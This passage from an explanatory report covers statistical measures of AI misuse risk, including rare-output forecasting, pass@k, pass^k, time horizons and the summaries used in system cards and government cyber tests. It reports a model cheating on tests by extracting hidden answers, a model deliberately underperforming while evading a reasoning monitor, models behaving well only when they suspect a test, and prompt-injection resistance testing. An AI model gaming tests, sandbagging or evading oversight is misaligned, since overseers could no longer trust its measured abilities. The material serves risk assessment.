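Jones and colleagues forecast the results of many queries from a much smaller number. Their method starts with the probability that each test query produces the unwanted behaviour, p. It converts each probability into a score:

score = −log(−log p)

The score rises with p and has no upper or lower limit, so any score converts back into a probability between 0 and 1. With natural logarithms, the score is about −2.6 when p is one in a million, −1.5 when p is 1% and 0.4 when p is 50%.

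Next, the method takes the ten highest scores and works out what fraction of the test queries score at least that high. For the highest score among 1,000 queries, the fraction is about one in 1,000. It then fits a straight line to the logarithm of this fraction:

log(fraction of queries above score s) = a × s + b

The slope a is negative because fewer queries reach higher scores. To forecast the highest score among n queries, the method finds the score that one query in n would exceed. The fraction is then 1/n, so:

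s = −(log n + b)/a

The last step converts s back into a probability, p = exp(−exp(−s)). The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of unusually large values. The extreme end of many distributions approaches a shape called the Gumbel distribution, in which this logarithm falls in a nearly straight line.

Suppose one test query in 100 has a probability p of at least 0.01%, and one in 1,000 has a probability of at least 0.1%. The base-10 logarithm of p has gone from −4 to −3, shrinking to three-quarters of its size. If the trend follows a straight line, the logarithm shrinks by the same factor with every further tenfold increase in the number of queries.

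| Number of queries | Highest probability expected for any query |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 0.56% |
| 100,000 | 2.1% |
| 1 million | 5.4% |

*A hypothetical forecast. The first two rows come from testing and the rest from extending the line.*

Jones and colleagues used these forecasts to predict three quantities:

- Worst-query risk is the highest probability for any of the n queries, as in the table.
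- Behaviour frequency is the fraction of queries with a probability above a chosen threshold. In the example, the line reaches 10% at about 6.6 million queries, so about one query in 6.6 million would be above 10%.
- Aggregate risk is the chance of at least one unwanted answer when the model answers each of the n queries once. It equals 1 minus the product of (1 − p) over all the queries.

Aggregate risk can be high even when the risk from the worst single query is low. If each of a million queries has a one-in-a-million chance of producing an unwanted answer, the chance of getting at least one is 63%, although no single query is worth retrying.

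The main experiment covered dangerous information about 19 chemical and biological substances. Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 queries for each substance and used 100 to 1,000 of them to forecast results for larger sets. They compared their method with a log-normal baseline, which fits a bell curve to all the scores and so relies mostly on typical queries.

| Quantity | Jones and colleagues' method | Log-normal baseline |
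|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Behaviour frequency, from 1,000 queries | 0.76 | 4.04 |
| Aggregate risk, from 1,000 queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |

*Average error in powers of ten. An error of 1 means that the forecast was ten times too high or too low.*

The new method's forecasts of worst-query risk were typically off by a factor of about 50, compared with about 250 for the baseline. Its forecasts were also less often too low (34% of the time, compared with 72% for the baseline), which matters because low forecasts give developers false reassurance.

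The new method's forecasts of worst-query risk were within a factor of ten 72% of the time. If the average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude covers the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by a factor of about 3,000 or more on average. A developer could use the method to notice a growing risk, but one forecast is too unreliable to show that a risk is acceptably small.

To save computing power, most of these experiments measured the probability of one fixed answer or keyword, although many other wordings could be just as harmful. In a smaller check on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues sampled complete answers and searched them for a keyword. Their forecasts of worst-query risk were off by an average of 0.17 powers of ten, and correctly predicted 75% of the time whether any query's probability would exceed 50%. Luck tends to raise the highest observed probabilities in a check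 like this, and may therefore raise the forecasts too.

The line depends on ten queries, so a different test set can give a noticeably different forecast. Jones and colleagues checked forecasts for sets up to about 1,000 times larger than the test, but a widely used model may receive millions of times as many queries as the test. Jones and colleagues also assume that the test queries come from the same distribution as later ones and that people don't adapt their queries to the model's answers. Attackers do adapt, and the effect of simple rewording in Angell and colleagues' study suggests that adapting could change the result greatly.

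Angell and colleagues combined the two approaches. They used importance sampling to estimate the probability for each query, then forecast the worst result among new queries. Estimates from 30% of their rewritten requests gave a good forecast for the other 70%. But they split the rewrites at random, so most of the original requests probably had versions in both groups. Forecasting results for entirely new requests would be harder.

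### Estimating risk without finding an example

These methods work best when testers can find some examples of the behaviour. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*, from 2024, argues for methods that don't need any. One reason is that a model might deliberately behave well whenever it suspects a test. It might fail to recognise a test only once in a trillion times, too rarely for testers to see, but its probability of causing harm would still be higher than a safe model's.

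The proposed solution is to study the model's internal activity. Suppose a catastrophic output requires 20 internal features to be active at once, and each is active on 1% of inputs. If the features are independent, the probability is 0.01^20, or 10^−40, which is far too small to measure by sampling. But if they always occur together, it is 1%. The estimate therefore depends heavily on how the features are related.

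*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) turned this into a testable problem called low-probability estimation. The aim is to estimate how often a model's output has some property, given a precisely defined distribution of inputs, when the property is too rare to measure by random sampling. Wu and Hilton used three very small language models and tried to predict how often a particular token would be the model's top choice. The true probabilities, measured with about 4.3 billion samples, ranged from one in a billion to one in 100,000. Each estimation method could use only about 65,000 samples.

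Two of their methods used importance sampling to search for inputs that made the token more likely. Another method split the model's internal activity on each input into two parts, then combined every first part with every second part. This turns 65,000 real samples into about 4.3 billion artificial ones, but it treats the two parts as independent. Importance sampling was the most accurate, followed by the recombination method and then random sampling.

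Wu and Hilton still saw a reason to study internal activity, because searching for inputs sometimes can't work. For example, a cryptographic hash function turns any input into a code that looks random. Finding an input that produces a particular code is practically impossible, but the probability of that code is easy to estimate if one treats the output as random.

A later method, described by Parulekar and Liu (2026) in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, splits the estimate into stages. It starts with simulated internal activity, then repeatedly selects the cases closest to producing the chosen token and varies them. An event with a probability of one in a million can be split into six stages that each have a probability of about 10%, and multiplying the estimates for the stages gives the estimated probability of the event.

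On the same small models, the new method generally did better when the scoring penalised high and low errors about equally. When the scoring penalised low estimates much more heavily, the older recombination method did better because it tended to overestimate. Input searches often found no examples of the rarest events and returned an estimate of zero. A safety tester might reasonably prefer a method that tends to overestimate, but would have to accept more false alarms.

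In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) calculated the approximate distribution of activity in each layer of simple neural networks from that of the layer before, without running any samples through the network. With the same amount of computation, random sampling could use 5,695 samples, which makes it worse than guessing zero for events rarer than about one in 5,700. The new method's typical error was still below 30% for events 100 times rarer.

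However, these networks were untrained, with random weights. Training adds structure that the method does not account for, and Wu and colleagues think that estimating rare events in trained networks may require information about how training changed the weights. Even the studies of small trained language models covered only single-token outputs. Wu and Hilton note that the behaviours people worry about usually involve long outputs or actions in the outside world, such as making and carrying out a plan.

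## When is the average, or steady success, the better measure?

For the ransomware group described earlier, the expected number of successes was a better measure of harm than pass@k. The same is true of any crime whose harm grows with every success. Suppose criminals use a model for 10,000 attempts at online fraud, and each success costs a victim $500. If 2% of attempts succeed on average, the expected result is 200 successes, which would cost victims $100,000 in total.

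This calculation needs only the average, even if some attempts are much harder than others or attempts tend to succeed or fail together, because expected values always add. If the fraud is equally likely to work 4% of the time or never, the criminals will get either about 400 successes or none, but the expected number is still 200. Comparing two models this way doesn't require choosing k. If attackers make the same attempts with both, the model with twice the average success rate does twice the expected harm, however many attempts they make.

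The average has to reflect the tasks that people actually attempt. A test usually gives every task the same weight, while attackers prefer tasks the system can do. Systems A and B from the first section both have an average success rate of 10%, so 1,000 attempts at random tasks would produce about 100 successes with either. If attackers knew which ten tasks A can do and attempted only those, 1,000 attempts would produce 1,000 successes with A and still only about 100 with B.

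Even when one success is enough, pass@k may add little to the average success rate. If kp is at most 0.1 on every task, pass@k is between 95% and 100% of k times the average success rate. The two measures then rank models the same way unless the models' average success rates differ by less than about 5%. The condition must hold for each task, not just for the average. With an average success rate of 0.1%, pass@10 is 1.0% if all tasks are equally hard, but 0.65% if the model succeeds 10% of the time on one task in 100 and never on the others.

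### How precisely can testers measure an average?

One run per task is enough to estimate an average success rate, while the usual estimator of pass@k needs at least k runs per task. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, give the variance of the average when testers draw M tasks at random from a wider set and run each one N times:

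variance = (τ² + q/N) / M

Here τ² is the variance of the success probability p across tasks, and q is the average of p(1 − p), the variance due to chance in a single run. Extra runs per task reduce only the second term, while extra tasks reduce both.

Suppose tasks' success probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and testers can do 400 runs in total. With 20 runs on each of 20 tasks, the standard error of the average is 6.8 percentage points. With one run on each of 400 tasks, it is 2.5 points. Milletarì and Kundu warn against treating repeated runs as if each were a new task. In their simulation of 20 tasks with 20 runs each, this mistake gave a standard error of 2.5 points instead of 7.3.

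An average also separates strong models better than pass@k does. Suppose two models attempt each of five tasks 20 times, and one succeeds 50% of the time on each task while the other succeeds 70% of the time. Their averages differ by 20 points, which is about three times the standard error of the difference. Their pass@5 values are 96.9% and 99.8%, and that difference is only about 1.5 times its standard error.

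On hard tasks, the average loses most of this advantage. When p is below about 33%, pass@5 has a larger standard error than the average, but the gap between two models' pass@5 scores is also larger than the gap between their averages, by nearly the same factor.

Milletarì and Kundu compared Qwen3.8-27B before and after extra reinforcement learning, on 507 business tasks in five groups. The training raised the average success rate in every group, by 3.9 to 14.5 points. The two versions did not differ significantly on pass@5, and they were almost the same on pass@20. One explanation is that training mainly made the model more reliable at tasks it could already do occasionally. If these tasks had been break-ins, the training would have helped an attacker with one try considerably, but it would have given an attacker with 20 tries almost no benefit.

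### Is pass@k too forgiving?

In January 2026, Brooker, an engineer who works on AI agents at Amazon Web Services, criticized pass@k as a measure of agent quality in *Pass@k is Mostly Bunk*. He calls it "exponentially forgiving" because some value of k will make almost any system look good. His example is a 20-sided die that "passes" when it lands on one chosen face. It passes 5% of the time, but its pass@25 is 72% and its pass@100 is 99.4%. A six-sided die has a pass@3 of 42% and a pass@10 of 84% (his post gives 45% and 83%).

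Brooker argues that people who use an agent for work are not satisfied if it succeeds once in ten tries. They also often need several steps to work in a row. He accepts pass@k where tasks are simple, a reliable check exists and no human is involved, but thinks anyone who uses it should justify it each time.

Some attacks meet those conditions. When an agent searches public code for flaws and a program tests each one, nobody has to check the failures. If the attacker can make 100 independent attempts, each with a 5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 99.4%. A measure that ignores failed attempts, which would mislead a customer, is therefore correct for this attacker.

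Brooker is still right that k needs a justification. Models with success probabilities of 5% and 10% both have a pass@100 above 99%, although the second needs half as many attempts per success on average. If the attacker can make only three attempts, the chances of at least one success are 14% and 27%. A tester who reports pass@100 therefore needs evidence that someone could make 100 attempts.

### When every step has to work

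Reliability matters when an attacker gets only one try, as the detection formula showed for guarded targets, or when an attack has many steps that must all work. If an attack has ten steps, each with an independent 90% chance of success, and any failure ends it, the whole attack succeeds with probability 0.9^10, or 35%. If each step's chance were 99%, the whole attack would succeed 90% of the time. A modest improvement in each step's reliability can therefore make a long attack practical.

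The average over the steps can mislead, because an attack with nine steps that always work and one that never does averages 90% but always fails. For a given average, the chance of completing all the steps is highest when they are equally reliable, so ten independent steps that average 90% have at most a 35% chance of all succeeding.

Long chains require high reliability only if the attacker can't try again after a failure. An attacker who can repeat each failed step once completes the ten steps 90% of the time. One who has to start over after a failure, but can make three attempts, has a 72% chance of succeeding at least once.

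A novice following laboratory instructions may be unable to repeat a failed step because they don't know which one failed. If each of 20 steps has a 95% chance of success, all of them succeed only 36% of the time. *METR Benchmarking*, an online reference page from Metavert, gives this figure for AI agents in general. An AI system secretly acting against its developers could also need steady success. If it had an independent 98% chance of evading each of 50 checks, it would evade them all about 36% of the time.

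### Measuring steady success with pass^k

The usual measure of steady success is pass^k (all k attempts succeed), which Yao and colleagues introduced in 2024 with τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents. If c of n attempts succeeded, the unbiased estimate is the share of all groups of k attempts that contain only successes:

pass^k ≈ C(c, k) / C(n, k)

*AgentWorld* (Agarwal, Das and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of eight successes in ten attempts. Eight attempts can be chosen from ten in 45 ways, and only one of these contains no failures, so the pass^8 estimate is 2.2%. The same results give a pass@8 of 100%. One more success would have raised the pass^8 estimate to 20%, but the average only from 80% to 90%. Ten attempts are therefore too few for a dependable pass^8 estimate.

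Raising the observed success rate to the power k gives 16.8% instead of 2.2%. Milletarì and Kundu explain that this shortcut overestimates on average, for the same reason that the similar shortcut for pass@k underestimates. The overestimate makes a model look more reliable at a dangerous task than it is.

*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, August 2026) found wide gaps between the two measures on useful work. The researchers gave 18 models 507 tasks, such as changing bookings and processing refunds, with 20 attempts per task. An automatic check of the company's records failed any attempt in which the agent had made a wrong or extra change or missed a required one. The open model Kimi-K3 had an average success rate of 57.4%, a pass@20 of 93.9% and a pass^20 of 17.6%. The paper appears to use the shortcut for pass^20, so the true gap is probably wider.

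Claude Opus 5 averaged 66.5% and had a pass^20 of 47.5%. It led Kimi-K3 by 9 points for someone who tries a random task once, but by 30 points for someone who needs 20 successes in a row.

Other tests show the same pattern with fewer attempts. In *SWE Atlas* (2026), coding agents' scores fell by a factor of two to three from pass@3 to pass^3. An average score can also be close to perfect while complete success remains unreliable. In *El Agente Gráfico*, Bai, Aldossary and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5 on chemistry exercises that allowed partial credit. Its average numerical score was 98.9%. But when a run counted as a success only if it had a perfect numerical score and more than 90% from a second marker, pass@3 was 99% and pass^3 was 54%.

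### Time horizons at 50% and 80%

A model's time horizon also depends on how reliably it has to succeed. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, skilled people first do most of the tasks, to show how long each one takes. A model then makes six runs at each task, and METR fits a logistic curve that relates its chance of success to the human time. If t is the human time and h is the 50% time horizon, the curve has the form:

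chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

The number β describes how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. Setting that chance to 80% gives a time horizon of h / 4^(1/β), which is always shorter than h.

| Model | 50% time horizon | 80% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 hours (2.7–10.4) | 49 minutes (21–105) |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 hours (3.3–13.6) | 66 minutes (32–132) |
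| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes (27–170) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.4 hours (3.9–11.6) | 90 minutes (52–159) |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.7 hours (3.1–12.8) | 54 minutes (24–109) |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | 17.4 hours (8.5–55.1) | 3.1 hours (1.6–6.7) |

*METR's estimates for models released from November 2025 to April 2026, with 95% intervals, as Metavert listed them in October 2026.*

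The required reliability can change which model looks stronger. Claude Opus 4.6 has nearly twice the 50% time horizon of Gemini 3.1 Pro but a shorter 80% time horizon, though the intervals overlap on both measures.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's estimates in November. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), newer models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. If the week is a 50% time horizon, METR's usual headline figure, and 80% horizons are still four to ten times shorter, the 80% horizon would be between 4 and 10 hours.

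A model's chance of success can vary widely between tasks of the same length, even at its 50% time horizon. METR gives the example of GPT-5, whose 50% horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Retrying would help mainly on the tasks with mixed results.

Threats that allow no failures would call for a much stricter threshold. Extending the fitted curve for Mythos Preview to 99% success gives a time horizon of about three and a half minutes. METR does not publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more very short tasks and a few broken tasks could distort the result. An attacker who can retry 60 times might care about the 5% horizon instead. The same curve puts that at several hundred hours, but only five of METR's 228 tasks took people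 16 hours or more, so almost no data supports the estimate.

The published horizons also depend on how METR analyses its results. In March 2026 METR corrected a modelling mistake, which lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed the results with a more flexible curve and found that going from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

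Cheating is a larger problem. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the model sometimes exploited flaws in the test, for example to extract hidden code that contained the answer. Metavert gives the model's 50% horizon as 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure, 71 hours if those runs are excluded, and over 270 hours if cheating counts as success. METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement.

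Real work may also be harder than the tests. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared 80% horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with figures for real work inside OpenAI and Google. The extrapolated horizons were 33 and 41 times as long. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear goals, but an attack on an unfamiliar network may not be self-contained or have clear goals.

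### If the assessor knew the harm

If an assessor knew how often people would attempt each task and how much harm each success would do, they could calculate the expected harm by multiplying both by the task's success probability and adding up the results across all tasks.

| Task | Attempts per year | Success probability | Harm per success | Expected harm per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stealing card details | 1,000 | 20% | $10,000 | $2 million |
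| Locking a hospital's files | 50 | 4% | $5 million | $10 million |
| Shutting down a power grid | 2 | 0.5% | $10 billion | $100 million |

*A hypothetical model with a total expected harm of $112 million a year.*

The average success rate over the three tasks is 8.2%. A safeguard that halved the success rate for stealing card details would cut that average to 4.8% but reduce expected harm by less than 1%. Halving the success rate for the power grid task would barely change the average but would reduce expected harm by 45%. Because expected harm includes the size of a catastrophe, it gives a rare one a large weight without any special measure of the tail.

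Pass@k belongs in this calculation when only the first success matters. If one working weapon design is enough because people can copy it, the assessor multiplies the harm by the chance of at least one success instead of the expected number of successes. If attackers will all choose the model's easiest task, the worst case is the right success probability. If they can favour easy tasks only to a limited extent, CVaR gives an upper limit on their average success rate. On this view, tail summaries substitute for information about attackers that the assessor doesn't have.

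Those facts are usually missing. Nobody knows how many people will try to shut down a power grid with a model's help, and showing that p is below 0.5% takes about 600 failed attempts. The harm could also vary widely. If it had a 90% chance of being $1 billion and a 10% chance of being $100 billion, its expected value would be $10.9 billion, and an assessor who used the most likely figure would underestimate it by a factor of about 11. An assessor who chooses k, or a tail of 5%, still lacks these facts, but can state one assumption openly instead of inventing a value for every harm.

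### Should catastrophes count for more than their size?

Some people would give catastrophes extra weight even if they knew every probability and death toll. Suppose a million people face the same danger, and a government can afford one of two safeguards. The first leaves ten deaths a year for certain. The second leaves a one-in-1,000 chance each year of 9,000 deaths, or nine expected deaths a year. Someone who minimises expected deaths picks the second, while someone who gives enough extra weight to catastrophe picks the first.

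Giving extra weight to deaths that happen at once favors the first safeguard, even though it leaves each person with a higher yearly chance of dying, ten in a million compared with nine in a million under the second. Losing 9,000 people at once would also overwhelm hospitals and might bring down a government, but the assessor can count those harms separately without giving the deaths themselves extra weight.

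A better argument for extra weight is that some losses are permanent. Consider a gambler who repeatedly stakes everything on a bet that doubles the money 60% of the time and otherwise loses it all. Expected wealth grows 20% a round, but after ten rounds the gambler has a 99.4% chance of having nothing. Many people would refuse this series of bets even if they understood the odds. They might also refuse to let a society run a small risk of collapse every year in return for larger average benefits.

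The disagreement is about whether better information would make tail measures unnecessary. Someone who uses CVaR because the numbers are missing should stop once the numbers are available, while someone who thinks catastrophes are worse than their expected harm would keep using it, but should apply it to amounts of harm rather than success probabilities. In the table, stealing card details has the highest success probability but the smallest harm per success, so a CVaR of success probabilities would give the most weight to the least serious crime.

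## What do developers and government testers report?

Large AI developers usually publish a system card with each new model, describing how they tested it and what they found. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute compared seven developers' tests, including how they summarized the results. Anthropic reported pass@30 on capture-the-flag tasks and pass@5 on a long-form virology test. OpenAI reported pass@12 on capture-the-flag tasks, consensus@32 on multiple-choice biology questions, and often pass@1 on tests of "self-improvement", meaning the ability to do AI research. The comparison lists no summary method for Google DeepMind or Meta, and no tests for DeepSeek, xAI or Zhipu AI.

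These choices make scores hard to compare. A model with a 5% chance of success on every task would score 5% on pass@1, 46% on pass@12 and 79% on pass@30. Someone comparing the two companies' capture-the-flag scores could easily mistake a difference in k for a difference in ability.

Under consensus@32, the model answers each question 32 times, but only its most common answer counts. If a question has two plausible answers and the model picks the right one 70% of the time, the consensus is right about 99% of the time. At 30%, the consensus is right only about 1% of the time, although pass@32 would be almost 100%. This measure suits a user who can ask repeatedly but can't tell which answer is correct, which is often the case for a novice with a biology question.

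### Several summaries in one system card

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September, uses averages for some tests and the best of several attempts for others.

| Test | What counts | Attempts | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, 41 browser flaws | Abilities shown in any attempt | 5 | 100% |
| SRE-Bench, 262 programs to reverse-engineer | Solved at least once | 4 | 99.2% |
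| Sandbox Bench, 22 software targets | Targets broken | – | 45.5% |
| Virology troubleshooting, 322 questions | Correct answers | – | 55.8% |
| Research debugging, 41 bugs | Bugs resolved | – | 78.0% |
| Hidden malicious instructions, 1,810 attacks | At least one successful attack | 15 | 8.5% |

*A dash means that OpenAI's description of the test gives no number of attempts.*

ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn a known flaw in a browser's JavaScript engine into a working attack. It has 16 steps of increasing severity, ending with arbitrary code execution (the ability to run any code on the target). For each flaw, OpenAI counts every step the model reached in any of five attempts, and gives full marks if any attempt achieved arbitrary code execution. The score can therefore exceed that of the best single attempt. For example, if one attempt reached steps 1 to 6 and another reached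 steps 1 to 4, 7 and 8, the model gets credit for eight steps.

Astra's 100% score doesn't show how reliably it exploits flaws, because a model that succeeded on only one of five attempts at each flaw would get the same score. OpenAI took the scoring rule, including the five attempts, from the test's designers rather than basing it on a threat model. OpenAI also suspects that Astra's training data inflated the score. On one task, Astra failed to exploit the intended flaw, then recalled a different published flaw and used that instead.

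SRE-Bench tests whether models can figure out how a program works without seeing its source code. OpenAI reports both pass@1 and pass@4 for it and adds up the tokens from all four attempts, including failures. GPT-5.6 Sol had a pass@4 of 68.7% and used about four times as many output tokens as Astra.

OpenAI gives no success rate for its most alarming cyber results. Its experts had Astra attack a widely used browser and an operating system with up to 64 helper agents, and took no part in the research themselves. After 29 hours, Astra broke into a version of the browser that lacked some of its usual protections, and 12 hours later it broke into the official release. It found and exploited a flaw in the operating system within 12 hours. These results show that Astra can succeed at such attacks at least once, but not how often an attacker could expect it to.

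The same card summarises outside tests by Irregular, which had less extreme results. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it had no success against fully hardened targets. Both sets of results can be right, because a model may break one well-defended browser, given enough time and helpers, and still fail on the hardest targets in a broader test.

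Irregular also gives separate averages for different skills. From GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, the success rate rose from 94% to 100% on simulated network attacks and from 85% to 100% on finding and exploiting flaws, but only from 51% to 52% on evading detection. One average over all the tasks would have hidden this difference. Evasion may matter more than the other two skills to an attacker who will lose access if caught.

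The card also reports Irregular's estimate that a success with Astra would cost about a third as much as one with GPT-5.6 Sol if both models had the same price per token. An attacker with a fixed budget could then expect about three times as many successes with Astra.

### Repeated attacks on safeguards

OpenAI reports the number of attempts most consistently when it tests Astra's resistance to attack. In one test, an automated attacker tries to get harmful help over a conversation and adapts to the model's replies. The attacker gets n attacks, and OpenAI counts the model as successful only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. The attacker's pass@n is 1 minus the model's success rate.

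Another set of tests covers prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page, email or other material to make an AI agent do something its user didn't ask for. In OpenAI's test, Astra resisted 99.79% of these attacks on average, compared with 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems' security, measured the chance of at least one success within 1, 10 or 15 attempts per scenario. Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded at least once in an estimated 8.5% of scenarios against Astra and 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol.

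Many attackers could try more than 15 times, and the result at 15 leaves a wide range of possibilities for 100. If every scenario were equally vulnerable and attempts were independent, the success rate against Astra would be:

1 − (1 − 0.085)^(100/15) ≈ 45%

If attacks succeeded within 15 attempts in every vulnerable scenario and never succeeded in the others, Astra's rate at 100 attempts would still be 8.5%. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the same reasoning gives a range from 27% to 88%. The two models' ranges overlap, so the results at 15 attempts don't guarantee that Astra would still be ahead at 100.

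The card does not justify its choice of 4, 5 or 15 attempts with an estimate of how many an attacker could make. According to the card, OpenAI thinks one harmful answer that gets past its safeguards matters less in biology, because someone trying to make a biological weapon would need repeated, tailored help with many steps. Under that threat model, how often the AI helps is a better measure than whether it ever helps.

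### Thresholds in words and thresholds in numbers

Companies' safety frameworks generally describe dangerous levels of ability in words. A model reaches OpenAI's Critical cyber level if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal. Neither condition includes a success rate or a number of attempts.

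This wording leaves room for judgment about the evidence. Before Astra's release, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical level because early results were so strong. In September, it concluded that Astra had reached that level. The first statement needed much weaker evidence than the second, and a cautious developer could act on it without knowing the model's success rate. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published in November, lists the tests that informed its decision on the Critical cyber level separately from those it ran for additional information.

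Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, each developer defines its own measurable levels of risk, based mainly on what a model can do. The code doesn't set a success rate or a number of attempts.

Individual tests do have numerical thresholds, at least in biology. OpenAI uses four tests to judge whether a model has reached its High level, meaning it could give novices meaningful help with known biological threats. Three of the thresholds are roughly the score of an expert at the 80th percentile, and the fourth, for hands-on knowledge, is the score of the experts' most common answers.

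| Test | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as correct | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 55.8% | 63.1% | 31% |
| Errors in published laboratory procedures | 41.4% | 45.4% | 54% |
| Hands-on knowledge, multiple choice | 63.3% | 90.0% | 80% |
| Errors in unpublished laboratory procedures | 48.4% | 63.5% | 36.4% |

OpenAI counts refusals as correct because a model that refuses might know the answer. This cautious assumption accounts for hidden knowledge but not for repeated attempts. It raises Astra's score on the hands-on knowledge test from well below the threshold to above it. With refusals counted as correct, Astra passed three of the four thresholds, and OpenAI took the precaution of treating it as High.

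The virology score is probably an average over several runs, since the test gives no partial credit and 55.78% of 322 questions is 179.6, not a whole number. SecureBio, the non-profit that supplied the questions, scored an earlier version of Astra at 57.8% after leaving out the questions the model refused. The same test has produced scores of 55.8%, 57.8% and 63.1%, and much of the spread probably comes from how the testers handled refusals.

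For the more dangerous Critical level in biology, OpenAI also tested a version of Astra trained not to refuse. On predicting how mutations affect a human protein, the ordinary version scored 0.40 and this one scored 0.35, where 1 is a perfect prediction. OpenAI put the higher of the two scores in its results table. Both scores were below OpenAI's threshold of 0.60, which it chose after internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts.

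The self-improvement tests mostly use average scores. In the debugging test, Astra resolved 78% of real bugs that had taken OpenAI's researchers hours or days to fix, which was below the threshold for High. Another test uses 72 machine-learning competitions and lets the model submit up to three solutions to each. The model receives its score after each submission and can use it to improve the next, whereas pass@k assumes independent attempts.

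None of these summaries would reveal a model that deliberately did badly. When OpenAI told Astra to underperform on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When the instructions also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read its reasoning caught less than 11% of the deliberate mistakes. These results don't show that Astra would underperform without being told to. But if a model did, repeating the test wouldn't help, because every attempt would fail for the same reason.

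### AISI's first two cyber ranges

AISI tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks, and reports both how often they finish an attack and how many steps they complete on average. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish "The Last Ones", a 32-step attack on a company network that AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. It finished in 3 of 10 attempts, each with up to 100 million tokens, and completed an average of 22 steps. The next-best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps and never finished the attack.

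The three complete attempts account for 96 of Mythos Preview's roughly 220 steps, so its seven failed attempts averaged about 18 steps each, only slightly more than the average attempt by Opus 4.6. Most of the difference between the models came from the three complete attempts, and the average number of steps partly hides this.

On the other hand, the average number of steps completed showed that Opus 4.6 was getting halfway through the attack when its success rate was zero. Pass@k would also have been zero. Testers need a measure of partial progress to detect a developing ability before the first success.

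Mythos Preview did not finish AISI's other range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates an attack on industrial equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary computer systems that came before the industrial ones, so the failure revealed little about whether it could attack the equipment itself.

AISI then tested a newer version of the same model. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this version finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10. AISI notes that a model can improve considerably without a new release, so a developer's test results can be out of date before the public sees a new model.

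Ten attempts are too few to measure the improvement precisely. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good and had nine successes between them in 20 attempts, the newer one would have six or more of those successes about 18% of the time. The first completions of Cooling Tower are further evidence that the improvement is real.

The newer version did much better on shorter tasks that test one skill at a time. It completed AISI's six longest tasks on every attempt, even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens. Each of these tasks would take an expert between 8 and 12 hours. The test therefore can't show further improvement, and the model's time horizon is very uncertain because AISI had no tasks long enough to make the model's success rate fall.

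### Kimi K3: averages and one success

In July, AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) mainly compares average scores, with 95% confidence intervals on its charts. On ExploitBench, Kimi K3 scored 32.2%, compared with 24.4% for GLM-5.2, the previous leader among models with downloadable weights. The leading US models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder.

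The two institutes also combined results from several tests into one score for each model's cyber ability. A model that scores 400 points higher than another has ten times the odds of solving a task. Kimi K3's confidence interval was wider than the others because its score came from ExploitBench alone, while the other models had taken more tests. The intervals show how much less certain Kimi K3's score is, which a ranking by average score would not.

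Kimi K3 did not achieve arbitrary code execution on any of the 41 ExploitBench tasks, while the leading US models achieved it on an average of 20. If the tasks were a random sample of similar flaws, this result would still be compatible with a success rate of up to about 7% for Kimi K3.

Kimi K3 reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading US models. It finished the range in 1 of 10 attempts, while the two most reliable models in earlier tests finished it in 6 and 7. UK AISI and CAISI concluded from the averages that Kimi K3 was well behind the leading models. But they also concluded from its single success that it could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own, once someone had given it access. AISI had drawn almost the same conclusion about Mythos Preview from three successes.

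Both conclusions are reasonable because they address different questions. The second is especially important for a model with downloadable weights, because anyone can keep running it after nine failures. But Kimi K3's true success rate is very uncertain, since one success in ten attempts is compatible with a rate from about 0.3% to 45%.

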